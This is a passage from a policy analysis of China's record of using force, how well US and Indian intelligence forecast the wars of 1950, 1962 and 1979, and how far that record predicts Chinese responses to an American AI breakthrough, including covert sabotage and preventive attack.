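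China's disputes with India were more violent. In June 2017 Chinese crews began extending a road on Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim. India, Bhutan's protector, sent soldiers to block them. Both sides withdrew after more than two months, without a death. In the spring of 2020 large Chinese forces moved up to several points on the disputed border in Ladakh and blocked Indian patrols. On 15 June the two sides fought in the Galwan valley, causing the first deaths on that border in 45 years. Beijing's reasons for the deployment are still unclear, though India had been building roads nearby and had changed Ladakh's legal status in 2019. China's top leaders almost certainly approved troop movements of that size, but there is no public evidence that they ordered the killing.

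When House Speaker Newt Gingrich visited Taiwan in 1997, Beijing did little more than complain. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited in 2022, the PLA responded with drills around the island, and it held more large exercises there in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

By Fravel's rules, the 2020 moves in Ladakh would probably count as a use of force, since he counted a similar occupation at Sumdurong Chu in 1986. The missile launches of 2022 might count too. Building the artificial islands would not, because China already held the reefs. That makes one or two uses of force in 14 years under Xi, compared with one every three and a half years from 1949 to 2005.

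China's use of economic pressure has grown much more. In 2010, Chinese exports of rare earths to Japan slowed during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and outsiders could not agree on who had ordered the slowdown. By contrast, China announced its rare-earth controls of October 2025 as national policy. China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation journal, describes several agencies working together to make these materials "an instrument of strategic denial."

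### Three ways of counting

Claims that China had become bolder were common before Xi took power. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, Johnston (2013) tested one that spread in 2010. He counted China's diplomacy as newly assertive only if it explicitly threatened another country with clearly more severe consequences than before, and he found no consistent pattern across seven much-discussed events of 2009 and 2010. When the Dalai Lama visited the White House in February 2010, for example, China's Foreign Ministry complained of "serious" interference, a milder word than the "crude" it had used in 2007.

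Johnston also used a monthly count of *People's Daily* articles mentioning sovereignty from 1990 on. The number rose in 2009 and 2010 but stayed below the levels that followed the crises of 1996, 1999, 2001 and 2005. He saw a fairly sharp change in this period perhaps only in the South China Sea. Dingding Chen and Xiaoyu Pu objected in *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014) that his definition of assertiveness was too narrow. Their objection matters even more for Xi's record, because building an island makes no explicit threat and would barely count under that definition.

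Chubb's *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* uses a broader measure, counting any statement or action that strengthened China's position in the South China Sea. It identifies 132 cases between 1970 and 2015 in which China did something new, or did something more often or over a wider area than in the year before. Chubb relied partly on Chinese yearbooks and internal chronologies because foreign news covers recent years much more thoroughly and would have exaggerated the increase.

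China stepped up its activity in some way in all but four of those years. The biggest change came in 2007, five years before Xi took power. Chubb counted 13 new or intensified acts of coercion, such as physically interfering with foreign ships, between 1970 and 2006. He counted 19 in the nine years from 2007, about six times the earlier yearly rate. The busiest year was 2012, when China seized Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines a few months before Xi became general secretary. In Xi's first three years, the average for all types of activity was 5.3 cases a year, almost the same as the 5.1 for the nine years as a whole. Chubb traces the 2007 change to decisions in the late 1990s to build up China's maritime law enforcement.

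Xi therefore inherited the push into the South China Sea. But Chubb sorted actions by type, not size, so a new patrol and an artificial island can each count as one case. His figures may understate how much the push grew under Xi.

Ketian Zhang counted only China's coercive responses since 1990 to energy and construction projects by Southeast Asian claimants. Chubb points out that her count leaves out anything China starts on its own. Zhang found that China turned to mostly nonmilitary pressure, which supports the view that it changed its methods while still avoiding war.

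In *China's National Security*, Heath (2025) concludes from official documents that China's leaders treat Taiwan mainly as a political problem and have shown little interest in risking war over it. In 2013 Xi set up a National Security Commission, which took over handling foreign threats and left the PLA in a supporting role. When Xi listed seven major risks in 2019, only one, the "external environment," implied any military danger. Heath contrasts this with 1969, when Lin Biao told the Party to prepare for a big war soon. The documents are useful evidence of the leaders' priorities, but Beijing wrote some of them partly for foreign readers, and they can't show what Xi would do in a crisis.

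### Czin's phases

Jonathan Czin, a former CIA analyst who directed China policy at the US National Security Council from 2021 to 2023, sees more variation within Xi's rule. In *The Four Seasons of Xi's Foreign Policy* (2026), he argues that Xi's real break with earlier leaders, who had mostly reacted to other governments, was to take the initiative and make those governments react to him.

The first phase of Xi's foreign policy lasted until about 2017 and included the air defense zone, the islands and the Belt and Road Initiative, a program of Chinese-financed construction abroad. The second phase, which began with Trump's trade war in 2018, was reactive. Chinese officials seemed to follow the rule "no concessions; no escalation," partly because China bought too little from the United States for Chinese tariffs to hurt much. Beijing hardly responded to the American chip controls of October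 2022 until the following summer, and it went ahead with a scheduled meeting between Xi and Biden.

By January 2025 China had built economic weapons modeled on American ones, and a third, more forceful phase began. China held out while American tariffs rose to 145 percent, and it retaliated by using its control of rare earths to hurt American companies. In October 2025, only weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump, Beijing announced wider controls on rare earths, which Czin thinks must have taken months to prepare. Soon after the meeting, it began a pressure campaign against Japan, whose prime minister had said that an attack on Taiwan would affect Japan's security. Czin suspects that Beijing also wanted to see whether Washington would stand up for an ally.

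According to Czin, Xi presses his advantage when he feels strong and grows more careful when he feels boxed in. This resembles the flexibility Johnston found in the Military Classics, and it conflicts with Christensen's and Fravel's theories, in which decline makes China more likely to fight. The Galwan clash and China's response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan fit Czin's account badly. Both happened during his reactive phase, and he calls the response to Pelosi a glaring exception to it. Czin's phases seem to describe Xi's dealings with Washington better than Xi's dealings with China's neighbors.

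### The peaking-power argument

The American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that China's rise is ending for lasting reasons and that rivals are closing in on it. They expect this to make China more dangerous, because its leaders may gamble if they recognize their situation while their forces are still strong enough to win something. Their argument applies Christensen's idea of a closing window to a whole country. They cite Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as precedents.

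There is substantial evidence that China is declining. Brands and Beckley expect it to lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million senior citizens between 2020 and 2035. Economic growth fell from about 10 percent a year around 2010 to about 5 percent. Property, which makes up most private wealth, has slumped. China also faces American controls on chip exports and new security partnerships such as AUKUS, which links Australia, Britain and the United States.

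*Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, published in China Leadership Monitor by Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House, disputes the argument. Hass accepts most of these problems but thinks China still has room to grow, and he points to its lead in fields such as electric cars and batteries. His main objection is that the argument requires China's leaders to believe their country is peaking, and he finds no public evidence that they do. In March 2024 Xi told American executives that the "China peak theory" would fail just as predictions of collapse had. Chinese officials and experts whom Hass met privately that year also tended to think that the West was declining. According to Czin, China's five-year plan of March 2026 described a "profound shift" in the balance of power that created opportunities for China.

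Leaders would say such things in public whether or not they believed them, and Hass concedes that privately insecure leaders might lash out. But the private conversations are some evidence that they do believe them, as is China's willingness to confront Washington over trade in 2025. Another weakness in the argument is its choice of precedents. The Soviet Union also stagnated, but it gave up its empire in Eastern Europe without a war.

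Czin thinks it would probably take a shock to China's exports or technological progress to make Beijing more restrained. Brands and Beckley's reasoning implies that the same shock could make Beijing desperate instead. China responded cautiously to the 2018 trade war and the 2022 chip controls, which supports Czin's view. But neither convinced Beijing that it had fallen behind for good, so they are weak evidence of how it would act if it believed that.

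### What Xi hears

Both accounts depend on what Xi believes, and those beliefs may be wrong. Burdette and colleagues, in RAND's guide for American policymakers, divide a government's security decisions into information, analysis and authorities. They want policymakers to ask what China's leaders are likely to know, how they will interpret it and who decides. Concentrated power could cause problems at each step.

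Xi depends on subordinates for information, and they may hold back bad news, as subordinates did under earlier leaders. In 2011 the PLA tested a new stealth aircraft while the American defense secretary was visiting, and the test caught Hu Jintao by surprise. Xi controls the military much more firmly than Hu did, but officers who fear him have another reason to hide mistakes.

The quality of analysis depends on whether anyone dares to offer a different reading. Mokry (2025) found that the influence of China's foreign policy experts depends on how close they are to the Party and state, and on how clearly leaders signal that they want advice. Experts would probably say little if Xi seemed to have made up his mind. A former American intelligence officer was more reassuring in Newsy's *Former US Officials Offer a Look Inside the PRC Intelligence Community* (2022), saying that Xi was not completely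 surrounded by yes-men and drew on his late father's contacts. But this is one anonymous remark, and it predates most of the purges.

As for authorities, Xi can decide faster than a committee could, and it is hard to think of anyone who could slow him down.

### The purges

Xi has removed many of the officers who would advise him on a war. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) reports a February 2026 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that he had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. The campaign at first targeted corruption, including in China's missile force, and later became more political. Two former defense ministers received suspended death sentences.

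The removals continued through 2026. In June six more generals lost their seats in the legislature (Zhang, 2026, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*). On 28 August the legislature dropped Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state's version of the Central Military Commission (AsiaOne, 2026, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*). Like Zhang Youxia, Liu had combat experience, from border clashes with Vietnam in the 1980s. The Politburo had no military member until Zhang Shengmin's promotion in October (Wu, 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*).

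Xi has begun to fill the gaps. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that new full generals hold key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers apparently fill many other senior posts. Outsiders identified the new regional commanders from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

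One argument is that the purges make war less likely because the PLA is less able to fight one. Ruby Osman, a China analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, told The Straits Times that upheaval on this scale would almost certainly cause problems for complex operations such as a full attack on Taiwan. She added that routine operations had continued and that Xi saw the disruption as worthwhile. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defense official, replied that removing corrupt officers makes the PLA stronger.

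China's history only partly supports this argument. The PLA's poor state in 1979 only delayed the invasion of Vietnam, and the 1969 ambush happened during the Cultural Revolution. A disorganized army seems to discourage leaders from large wars more than from small attacks.

The purges could also make war more likely. If Scobell is right that Chinese soldiers have often been more reluctant than politicians to use force, Xi has removed people who might have urged caution. Their replacements may not want to admit that the PLA isn't ready. Czin adds that many of Xi's senior colleagues will probably retire at the Party congress in 2027, and that newcomers could compete for his favor by sounding tough. But he notes that by then Xi will have long experience and may discount their advice.

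On balance, the purges probably lower the risk of a planned invasion over the next year or two. But they may raise the risk that China misjudges a smaller confrontation, because such a confrontation requires less preparation and depends more on the information Xi receives.

### Mao and Deng as evidence about Xi

Mao sent troops to Korea about a year after founding the PRC, and Deng invaded Vietnam about two months after becoming the dominant leader. Both had spent years in wartime commands, and both governed a poor country with few ways to hurt an opponent short of war. Xi has never fought in a war. He can hurt an opponent by cutting off exports or sending coast guard ships, and he has more to lose from a war that disrupts trade. For ordinary disputes over territory or sanctions, his own 14 years in power are much better evidence of how he would act than anything Mao or Deng did.

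But Xi has not yet faced the kind of threat that led to the earlier wars, either a hostile army approaching China's border or a neighboring ally about to fall. For a crisis that serious, the older decisions are still among the best evidence. In 1950 and 1979 China went to war because one dominant leader wanted to, even though some senior colleagues had doubts. In 1950 those colleagues could at least delay Mao, but Xi has removed most of the generals who might have done the same.

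## How well Western intelligence forecast Chinese uses of force

Before China went to war in 1950, 1962 and 1979, American and Indian analysts tried to predict what it would do, and many of their estimates are now public. They had intercepted messages, agents' reports and diplomatic cables that most outside writers on China never see. They were badly wrong in 1950 and 1962 and did fairly well in 1979.

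### Four estimates on Korea

A hastily assembled special staff wrote most of the CIA's Korea estimates in the summer of 1950. On 8 September, a week before the Inchon landing, the staff reported that about 400,000 Chinese troops were near the Korean border or moving toward it. It also noted military construction along the Yalu and newly arrived aircraft, and thought recent propaganda might be preparing people for an open attack. But it judged that China was more likely to help indirectly, by adding "Manchurian volunteers" to North Korean units, because open intervention would have serious consequences.

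At the end of September 1950, Zhou Enlai said in a speech that China would not let a neighbor be invaded. Others took parts of the speech as a threat to enter Korea, but the CIA (1950) wrote in its weekly summary of 6 October that Zhou had made many of these remarks before and that those parts meant something less drastic.

The most authoritative estimate, the CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), followed on 12 October. President Truman had asked for it, and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to the text. It called full-scale Chinese intervention a continuing possibility but "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on global war. The analysts thought that China feared a war with the United States, that the best moment to intervene had passed, and that secret aid would bring most of the same benefits. They also expected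 China to suffer extremely heavy losses if it intervened openly without Soviet air cover, which might not come.

This was a good description of Beijing's position that day, when Mao agreed to stay out for lack of Soviet aircraft. The Politburo reversed the decision the next day. The analysts wrongly assumed that China's reasons for staying out would hold for the rest of the year.

Chinese troops attacked in Korea on 25 October 1950. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), based on what analysts knew on 6 November, estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 Chinese soldiers were in the country. Eliot Cohen, in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, counts about 180,000 across the Yalu by the end of October. The CIA analysts thought China wanted to halt the UN advance and preserve a communist government in Korea, and they warned that it could force the UN back with a powerful assault.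 On 24 November the CIA expected China to hold its ground in North Korea, build up its forces in Manchuria, and try to get the UN out by intimidation and diplomacy. The main Chinese offensive began within two days.

### What the CIA thought it had got wrong

In 1955 the CIA's historical staff reviewed these estimates and concluded that the agency had always been aware of the threat and had left no doubt that China could intervene with powerful or decisive force. But analysts had often misread signs that China intended to intervene, mainly because they misjudged Chinese and especially Soviet strategy. Policymakers knew about the danger, but the tone of the reporting suggested that China would not intervene.

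The analysts treated Beijing as an arm of Moscow. In July 1950 they wrote that China would almost certainly comply if the Soviet Union asked it to fight. They believed that Chinese intervention risked a world war and that Moscow did not want one, so they expected China to stay out. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose 2001) argues that the anti-communist mood in Washington had silenced the China scholars who might have challenged this view. The theory was partly right, since Stalin did press Mao to fight, but it left out China's own reasons, such as fear for its border.

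The historical staff also found that analysts had failed to imagine whole Chinese armies fighting as "volunteers" while both governments avoided declaring war. Analysts often wrote about Chinese volunteers but pictured small additions to the North Korean army, so they kept assuming that China could not play a decisive part without starting a much larger conflict.

The conclusion that the CIA recognized China's capability needs some qualification. MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo, which supplied much of Washington's information, tracked the buildup in Manchuria fairly well, from 116,000 regular troops in July to at least 415,000 in early November. But on 25 November it estimated that only 70,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea. Five days later it raised the estimate to nearly 210,000, which Cohen says was still about 90,000 too low.

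Tokyo also underrated how well Chinese soldiers could fight. Interrogations of North Korean prisoners suggested that American bombing had cut some divisions to a tenth of the supplies they needed, and Tokyo expected bombing to cripple the Chinese too. But Chinese units needed fewer supplies and were very good at hiding on the march. Washington's main error was misjudging China's motives. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office, was one of the few officials to get them right, and he argued for most of November that China had large aims.

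### Maps, vaccines and a train wreck

The best warning in 1950 came from ordinary Chinese telegrams. A team of eight to twelve linguists and reporters at the Armed Forces Security Agency, the forerunner of the National Security Agency, read unencrypted civilian messages that mentioned army units and where they were. Vanderpool, in *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, describes how they followed several armies from southern and central China to the Korean border. (COMINT is communications intelligence.)

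Other analysts often found an innocent explanation. In July, Army intelligence took the first troop movements for preparations to invade Taiwan, which was reasonable at the time. In October, freight piled up around Shanghai because the military had taken over the railroads, but a Pentagon committee blamed a train wreck farther up the line. In November, Chinese medical officers ordered urgent vaccinations for troops in Manchuria against diseases common in North Korea, and 30,000 maps of Korea went north from Shanghai. Army analysts estimated that a division might need about 1,000 maps, so this was enough for thirty divisions, the number that then attacked. When the analysts had heard about only the first 10,000 maps, they decided these were probably for Chinese "volunteers" already in Korea.

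Vanderpool thinks nobody who received these reports should have been surprised when China intervened. That judgment is too harsh for early October, when China's leaders were still changing their minds, but fair for late November.

### Washington and Delhi before the 1962 war

In the spring of 1962 the White House asked the CIA how far the border dispute between China and India might go. The agency's Office of National Estimates answered on 7 May, in *Likely Developments in the Sino-Indian Border Dispute* (1962), that the odds were "strongly against a major military escalation." It expected patrol clashes and other small fights, mostly involving no more than a company on each side. China already held the land it wanted in Aksai Chin, its economy was in serious trouble, and supplying its existing forces in Tibet was a severe strain.

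These facts were mostly right, but the analysts wrongly assumed that a weakened China would avoid trouble. Its weakness made its leaders readier to fight India. The analysts also had little information about troop movements to check their reasoning against, since they knew only roughly where China's 110,000 soldiers in Tibet were. But they were writing five months before the war, before India had set up its post at Dhola and before Washington had reassured Beijing about Taiwan. They also warned that small clashes could make it harder for either side to back down. The next formal estimates came too late to serve as warnings. *The Sino-Indian Conflict* (1962), a special national estimate, cites an earlier one dated 9 November, when the war was almost three weeks old.

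India had a closer view and more reason to get the forecast right. After the war, Lieutenant General T. B. Henderson Brooks and Brigadier Prem Bhagat investigated India's defeat for the army. The government kept their report secret, but Neville Maxwell put part of it on his website. Joshi (2014), in *Henderson-Brooks Report, an analysis*, describes the meeting of 2 November 1961 that produced the forward policy. B. N. Mullik, the head of India's Intelligence Bureau, told the meeting that China would not react to new Indian posts and was unlikely to use force against them even where it could. In its review for 1959–60, the army's own intelligence branch had instead predicted that China would resist by force any attempt to retake territory it held.

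Those at the meeting allowed for the possibility that Mullik was wrong by ordering the army to place strong forces behind the new posts, where they could be supplied and respond quickly. Army headquarters left out this instruction when it passed on the orders, and Ladakh, the western sector, had almost no such forces anyway. In August 1962 the army's Western Command reported that the Chinese badly outnumbered it and recommended suspending the forward policy. Headquarters still believed that a major Chinese attack was unlikely. At a meeting on 22 September, after Chinese troops had surrounded Dhola, the army chief expected China to reinforce there or retaliate in Ladakh. The foreign secretary did not expect retaliation, and the government went ahead with its plan to drive the Chinese out.

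According to The Assam Tribune's *Nehru's forward policy proved disastrous*, General B. M. Kaul, a senior officer closely involved in the policy, later wrote that the general view at these meetings was that China would not seek a showdown. Poor intelligence was part of the problem. According to the Daily Times, Henderson Brooks called the Intelligence Bureau's information "haphazardly collected, badly processed, unimaginatively put across and inefficiently disseminated." But Delhi's policy also depended on the forecast. An official who accepted that China might attack would have had to call for abandoning the posts or moving up forces India didn't have.

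The Hindu writes that the government could have prevented the disaster by listening to its field commanders. This may be true, but Henderson Brooks and Bhagat had no access to the files of the prime minister's office, the Defence Ministry or army headquarters. They relied on the papers of the regional commands, which naturally contain those commands' warnings.

Some signs of the attack were visible to everyone. The journalist Bertil Lintner writes that the Indians had seen a massive Chinese buildup across the border, and that Chinese forces bombarded Dhola on 19 October. The size and coordination of the main attack the next day still stunned the Indians.

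### A 60 percent warning in 1979

The CIA's *Alert Memorandum on China-Vietnam-USSR* (1979), dated 14 February, put the chance that China would attack Vietnam at about 60 percent. China invaded three days later. A footnote defined an alert memorandum as a warning about a serious possible development, not a prediction, but this one can still be scored as a forecast because it gave a probability.

By the analysts' count, China had at least 200,000 troops in the border area and more than 600 combat aircraft at nearby bases, and trains were carrying supplies toward the front. China was also digging trenches in Xinjiang, which borders the Soviet Union, and apparently evacuating perhaps a million civilians. The analysts treated these defenses as a major sign that China was serious about attacking Vietnam. Such large preparations for a Soviet attack were very expensive, and China had much less reason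 to make them if it only wanted to frighten Vietnam.

Deng kept saying that Vietnam needed a lesson, but other Chinese officials gave reasons for not attacking, and some of them seemed to be following instructions from the Foreign Ministry. The analysts had no direct evidence that China had decided to invade. The Politburo had backed the war six weeks earlier, so the analysts' 60 percent estimate now looks low, but it was sensible given the evidence they had.

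The analysts were also largely right about the size of the attack. In January they had expected a brief, shallow incursion. By February they thought China might well rout the border forces, drive far enough to threaten Hanoi without attacking it, and withdraw after several weeks. China took Lang Son, on the road to Hanoi, and left within a month. The CIA's *VN-PRC-USSR-Kampuchea* (1979), notes for the agency's director from that April, put the whole buildup at more than 400,000 men, of whom perhaps 130,000 had fought inside Vietnam.

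The analysts expected Moscow to send weapons to Vietnam and issue warnings if the Chinese attack stayed shallow. If China began to threaten Hanoi, they thought Moscow might also hold military demonstrations on the Chinese border, seize river islands or make quick raids. Moscow sent aid, ships and transport aircraft but did not attack China. The analysts were right that it wanted to avoid a large ground war, and if anything they had expected a stronger response than it gave.

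### Scoring the forecasts

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to score probability forecasts. In its simplest form, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The 60 percent forecast of 1979 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Answering every question with 50 percent always scores 0.25, so a higher average is worse than guessing.

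The earlier analysts made their forecasts in words, which have to be converted to numbers for scoring. If "not probable" means 20 percent, the main Korea forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Sherman Kent, who headed the Office of National Estimates in 1962, later proposed that "probably not" should mean about 30 percent, which would improve the score to 0.49. The same October 1950 estimate also contained correct forecasts that China would not invade Taiwan or Indochina that year.

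| Forecast | Probability of the event | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950: full Chinese intervention in Korea that year | 20% (assumed) | Yes | 0.64 |
| October 1950: Chinese invasion of Taiwan that year | 20% (assumed) | No | 0.04 |
| October 1950: Chinese invasion of Indochina that year | 20% (assumed) | No | 0.04 |
| May 1962: major escalation between China and India | 10% (assumed) | Yes | 0.81 |
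| February 1979: Chinese attack on Vietnam | 60% (stated) | Yes | 0.16 |

The average score for the three wars is 0.54, much worse than guessing. Adding the two correct forecasts about Taiwan and Indochina lowers it to 0.34, and the three forecasts of October 1950 alone average 0.24. The result depends heavily on which forecasts a scorer includes, and histories of intelligence usually focus on the failures.

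A good average score can also mislead. China began or entered a large war in three of the 77 years after 1949, or about 4 percent. An analyst who forecast a 4 percent chance of a large war every January would have an excellent average score of about 0.04 but would never have warned anyone. Governments need a forecaster who raises the estimate when war is close and lowers it afterward. By that standard the 1979 warning was useful, though one forecast is not enough to show that the same forecasters would usually do well. If China had not attacked, the same 60 percent forecast would have scored 0.36.

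### False alarms and 2027

Forecasters have also warned of Chinese attacks that never came. In March 1955 Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the US Navy, told reporters privately that he expected China to attack Matzu in mid-April, but it didn't. In 1963 a CIA deputy director, Ray Cline, told the White House that there were "strong reasons to be concerned about the possibility" of another Chinese attack on India, according to Zee News' *When CIA feared China could attack India again after bloody 1962 war*. No attack came that year or the next, though Cline's wording was so cautious that almost no outcome could have proved it wrong. Earlier, in May, the CIA's *Chinese Communist Ground Threat Against India from Tibet and Sinkiang* (1963) was more careful. It put about 120,000 Chinese troops near the border and explicitly gave no estimate of what China intended.

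More recently, US Air Force general Mike Minihan wrote to his officers in January 2023 that he had a gut feeling the United States would fight China in 2025. No war broke out that year.

The best-known forecast yet to be tested is that China will attack Taiwan by 2027. It comes mainly from Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, who told a Senate committee in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. People who cite 2027 as an invasion date often leave this out and treat a deadline for military readiness as a prediction of invasion.

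In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. This may well be right, especially since Xi has removed so many senior commanders. But the assessment describes present plans, as the estimate of 12 October 1950 in effect did, and leaders can change their plans. If 2027 passes without an invasion, that will not show that there was never any danger, although a forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance of one will have a better Brier score (0.04) than a forecaster who gave 60 percent (0.36).

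### Warning without troop movements

Before all three wars China had to move soldiers and supplies, and outsiders saw at least part of this. These movements were a much more reliable guide than analysts' theories about Chinese intentions. Analysts expected Beijing to obey Moscow in 1950 and to be cautious in 1962 because of its economic troubles. Seeing troop movements helped only when analysts revised their forecasts in response, as they did between January and February 1979. In 1950 they saw much of the buildup but explained it away.

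Moving an army is good evidence of a coming attack because it is expensive, takes weeks and is hard to hide. A covert cyberattack on an American datacenter would need no comparable buildup. The attackers might already have had access for years, so discovering them would show that China could attack but not that it was about to.

The best substitute may be preparations for retaliation, like the trenches and evacuations in Xinjiang. If Beijing planned to sabotage an American AI project and expected Washington to find out, it might first defend its own datacenters and power grid better, or call home engineers working in American laboratories. It could do these things for ordinary reasons too, so a sudden change would be more informative than the preparations alone. An informant or an intercepted order would be better evidence, but very few people might know about the plan. In 1950 American linguists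 learned a great deal from routine messages about maps and vaccinations, which a small team of hackers would have no reason to send.

If Beijing were confident that nobody would trace the attack, it might not prepare for retaliation. Forecasters might then not learn from their mistakes, because they can't score a forecast if they don't know what happened.

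## How far the record transfers to a rival's AI breakthrough

Using the wars of 1950, 1962 and 1979 to predict how China would respond to an American AI breakthrough is reasoning by analogy. Governments often reason this way, and two political scientists who studied the habit found that such analogies frequently mislead.

### How analogies mislead

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong asked why the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and with France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argued that they used these comparisons to judge what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which remedies might succeed. Korea influenced them most. They concluded that American troops could save a southern ally from a communist north, but that China would intervene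 again if the Americans invaded the north. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam's government was far weaker than South Korea's had been, but he didn't change their minds. Drawing on psychology, Khong argued that people choose an analogy for its surface resemblance and then keep it even when someone shows them the differences.

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn most from events they lived through early in their careers and from events that changed their country, and that they pay more attention to how these events turned out than to why. Deng may have made this mistake in 1979 if Jost is right that he modeled the invasion of Vietnam on the 1962 war with India, because India had much less to give up than Vietnam did.

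Jervis's argument also suggests that Xi may not draw on the wars Western analysts study. Xi was nine when China attacked India. The 1979 war with Vietnam may have left an impression, since he was then starting his career as a secretary to Geng Biao, a senior official at the Central Military Commission. But he has spoken of the Soviet collapse, which happened when he was 38, as a warning to the Party. If that is his main example of losing to the United States, he might respond to an AI breakthrough by tightening control at home.

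People who expect sabotage compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr argues that they have the logic backwards. He says nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both countries to be able to strike first and to keep threatening to do so.

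### The wars and a breakthrough compared

One way to avoid these errors is to compare the cases one feature at a time before borrowing a conclusion.

| Feature | Wars of 1950, 1962 and 1979 | An American AI breakthrough | Effect on the chance of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A neighboring ally, disputed land or regional influence | Possibly China's survival as a great power, if its leaders believe the boldest claims about AI | Raises it |
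| Visibility | China could see troops and outposts | Satellites show datacenters but not what a model can do | Lowers it |
| Location | On or near China's border | Mostly inside the United States | Lowers it |
| Opponent's strength | China could mass more troops locally | China would have no local advantage | Lowers it |
| Nuclear retaliation | Possible in 1950 and, from the Soviet Union, in 1979 | Possible after a missile strike, very unlikely after covert sabotage | Lowers it for open attacks |
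| Reversibility | China could stop fighting and withdraw | The American lead might fade or might be permanent | Depends on what leaders expect |
| Time to decide | Weeks in 1950, months in 1962 and 1979 | Unknown | Lowers it if progress is slow |
| Deniable options | Few, apart from calling soldiers volunteers | Cyberattacks, insiders, hired saboteurs | Raises it |
| Teaching a lesson | The opponent could comply by stopping or pulling back | American companies would probably rebuild and add guards | Lowers it |

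Some features matter far more than others, and several depend on the kind of attack, so adding up the rows would be a mistake. All three wars were open attacks by ground troops on nearby land. An open attack on American AI would mean firing missiles at the American mainland. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. For that kind of attack, most of the differences are reasons to expect restraint.

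Covert sabotage is harder to judge from China's past wars because China had no comparable option when it fought them. Sabotage also avoids the problem of distance and most of the nuclear risk. A forecaster therefore needs two estimates, a very low one for an open attack and a higher but much less certain one for sabotage.

Sabotage is also less suited than open war to teaching a rival a lesson, which was part of China's purpose in fighting India and Vietnam. A lesson works only if the victim knows who attacked and how to avoid another attack. Washington might mistake covert sabotage for an accident and carry on, but Beijing would lose the protection of secrecy if it revealed its role. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney suggests that China could partly solve this problem by starting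 with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, so that American officials gradually learned what it would not tolerate and had time to negotiate. But those officials would have to interpret the attacks correctly, and foreign governments misread China's much plainer warnings in 1950 and 1962.

### The best case for transfer

China's leaders have often fought because they expected their position to get worse, and a permanent American lead in AI would be a bigger decline than any they have faced. The usual objection to this analogy is that they fought over declines they could reverse immediately by force, such as by driving back an army or clearing outposts. When they fell behind in technology, they built, bought or stole their own. A defender of the analogy can reply that in those cases they believed they could catch up, and that nobody knows what they would do without that belief. This is a fair reply,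 but the belief still seems secure, since Chinese AI models are only some months behind American ones.

China has also reacted strongly when American power moved closer, in Korea in 1950 and around Taiwan several times since, though in the Taiwan crises of the 1950s it attacked Nationalist forces and avoided fighting the Americans directly. Training a model in Texas does not move American power closer to China in the same way. But AI also depends on a place near China, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips. If American progress in AI made Beijing want to use force, Taiwan, which it already claims, would be a more familiar target than a datacenter in Texas.

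Washington could also encroach by threatening China's own AI projects. In August 2026 a CNAS report recommended that American policymakers hold an exercise to test when and how they might stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the report as a call to begin preparing drills. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which used the words "utterly reckless" in its headline, objected to treating an imagined technology as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure and warned that this would push the competition toward a shooting war. PLA doctrine permits China to strike first if an enemy is clearly preparing to attack it. China's record is therefore a better guide to how it would respond to American preparations for a strike than to how it would respond to American progress in AI.

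The third argument is that China fought the United States in 1950, when China was far weaker than it is now and had no nuclear weapons. This shows that Chinese leaders will sometimes take on a stronger power. But in 1950 they fought next to their own border, with a hostile army approaching, and expected a much smaller war than they got.

China called the troops it sent to fight in Korea in 1950 "volunteers," a label that helped it and the United States avoid a declared war. Hackers whom Beijing could disown might serve the same purpose today. The comparison is reasonable for small acts of sabotage that the United States could choose to overlook, but it weakens as the damage grows.

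### Beliefs about a lasting lead

The few studies of preventive attack that focus on AI rely mostly on theory and scenarios. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that war is improbable in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A second version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this comparison from wars to preventive attacks generally.

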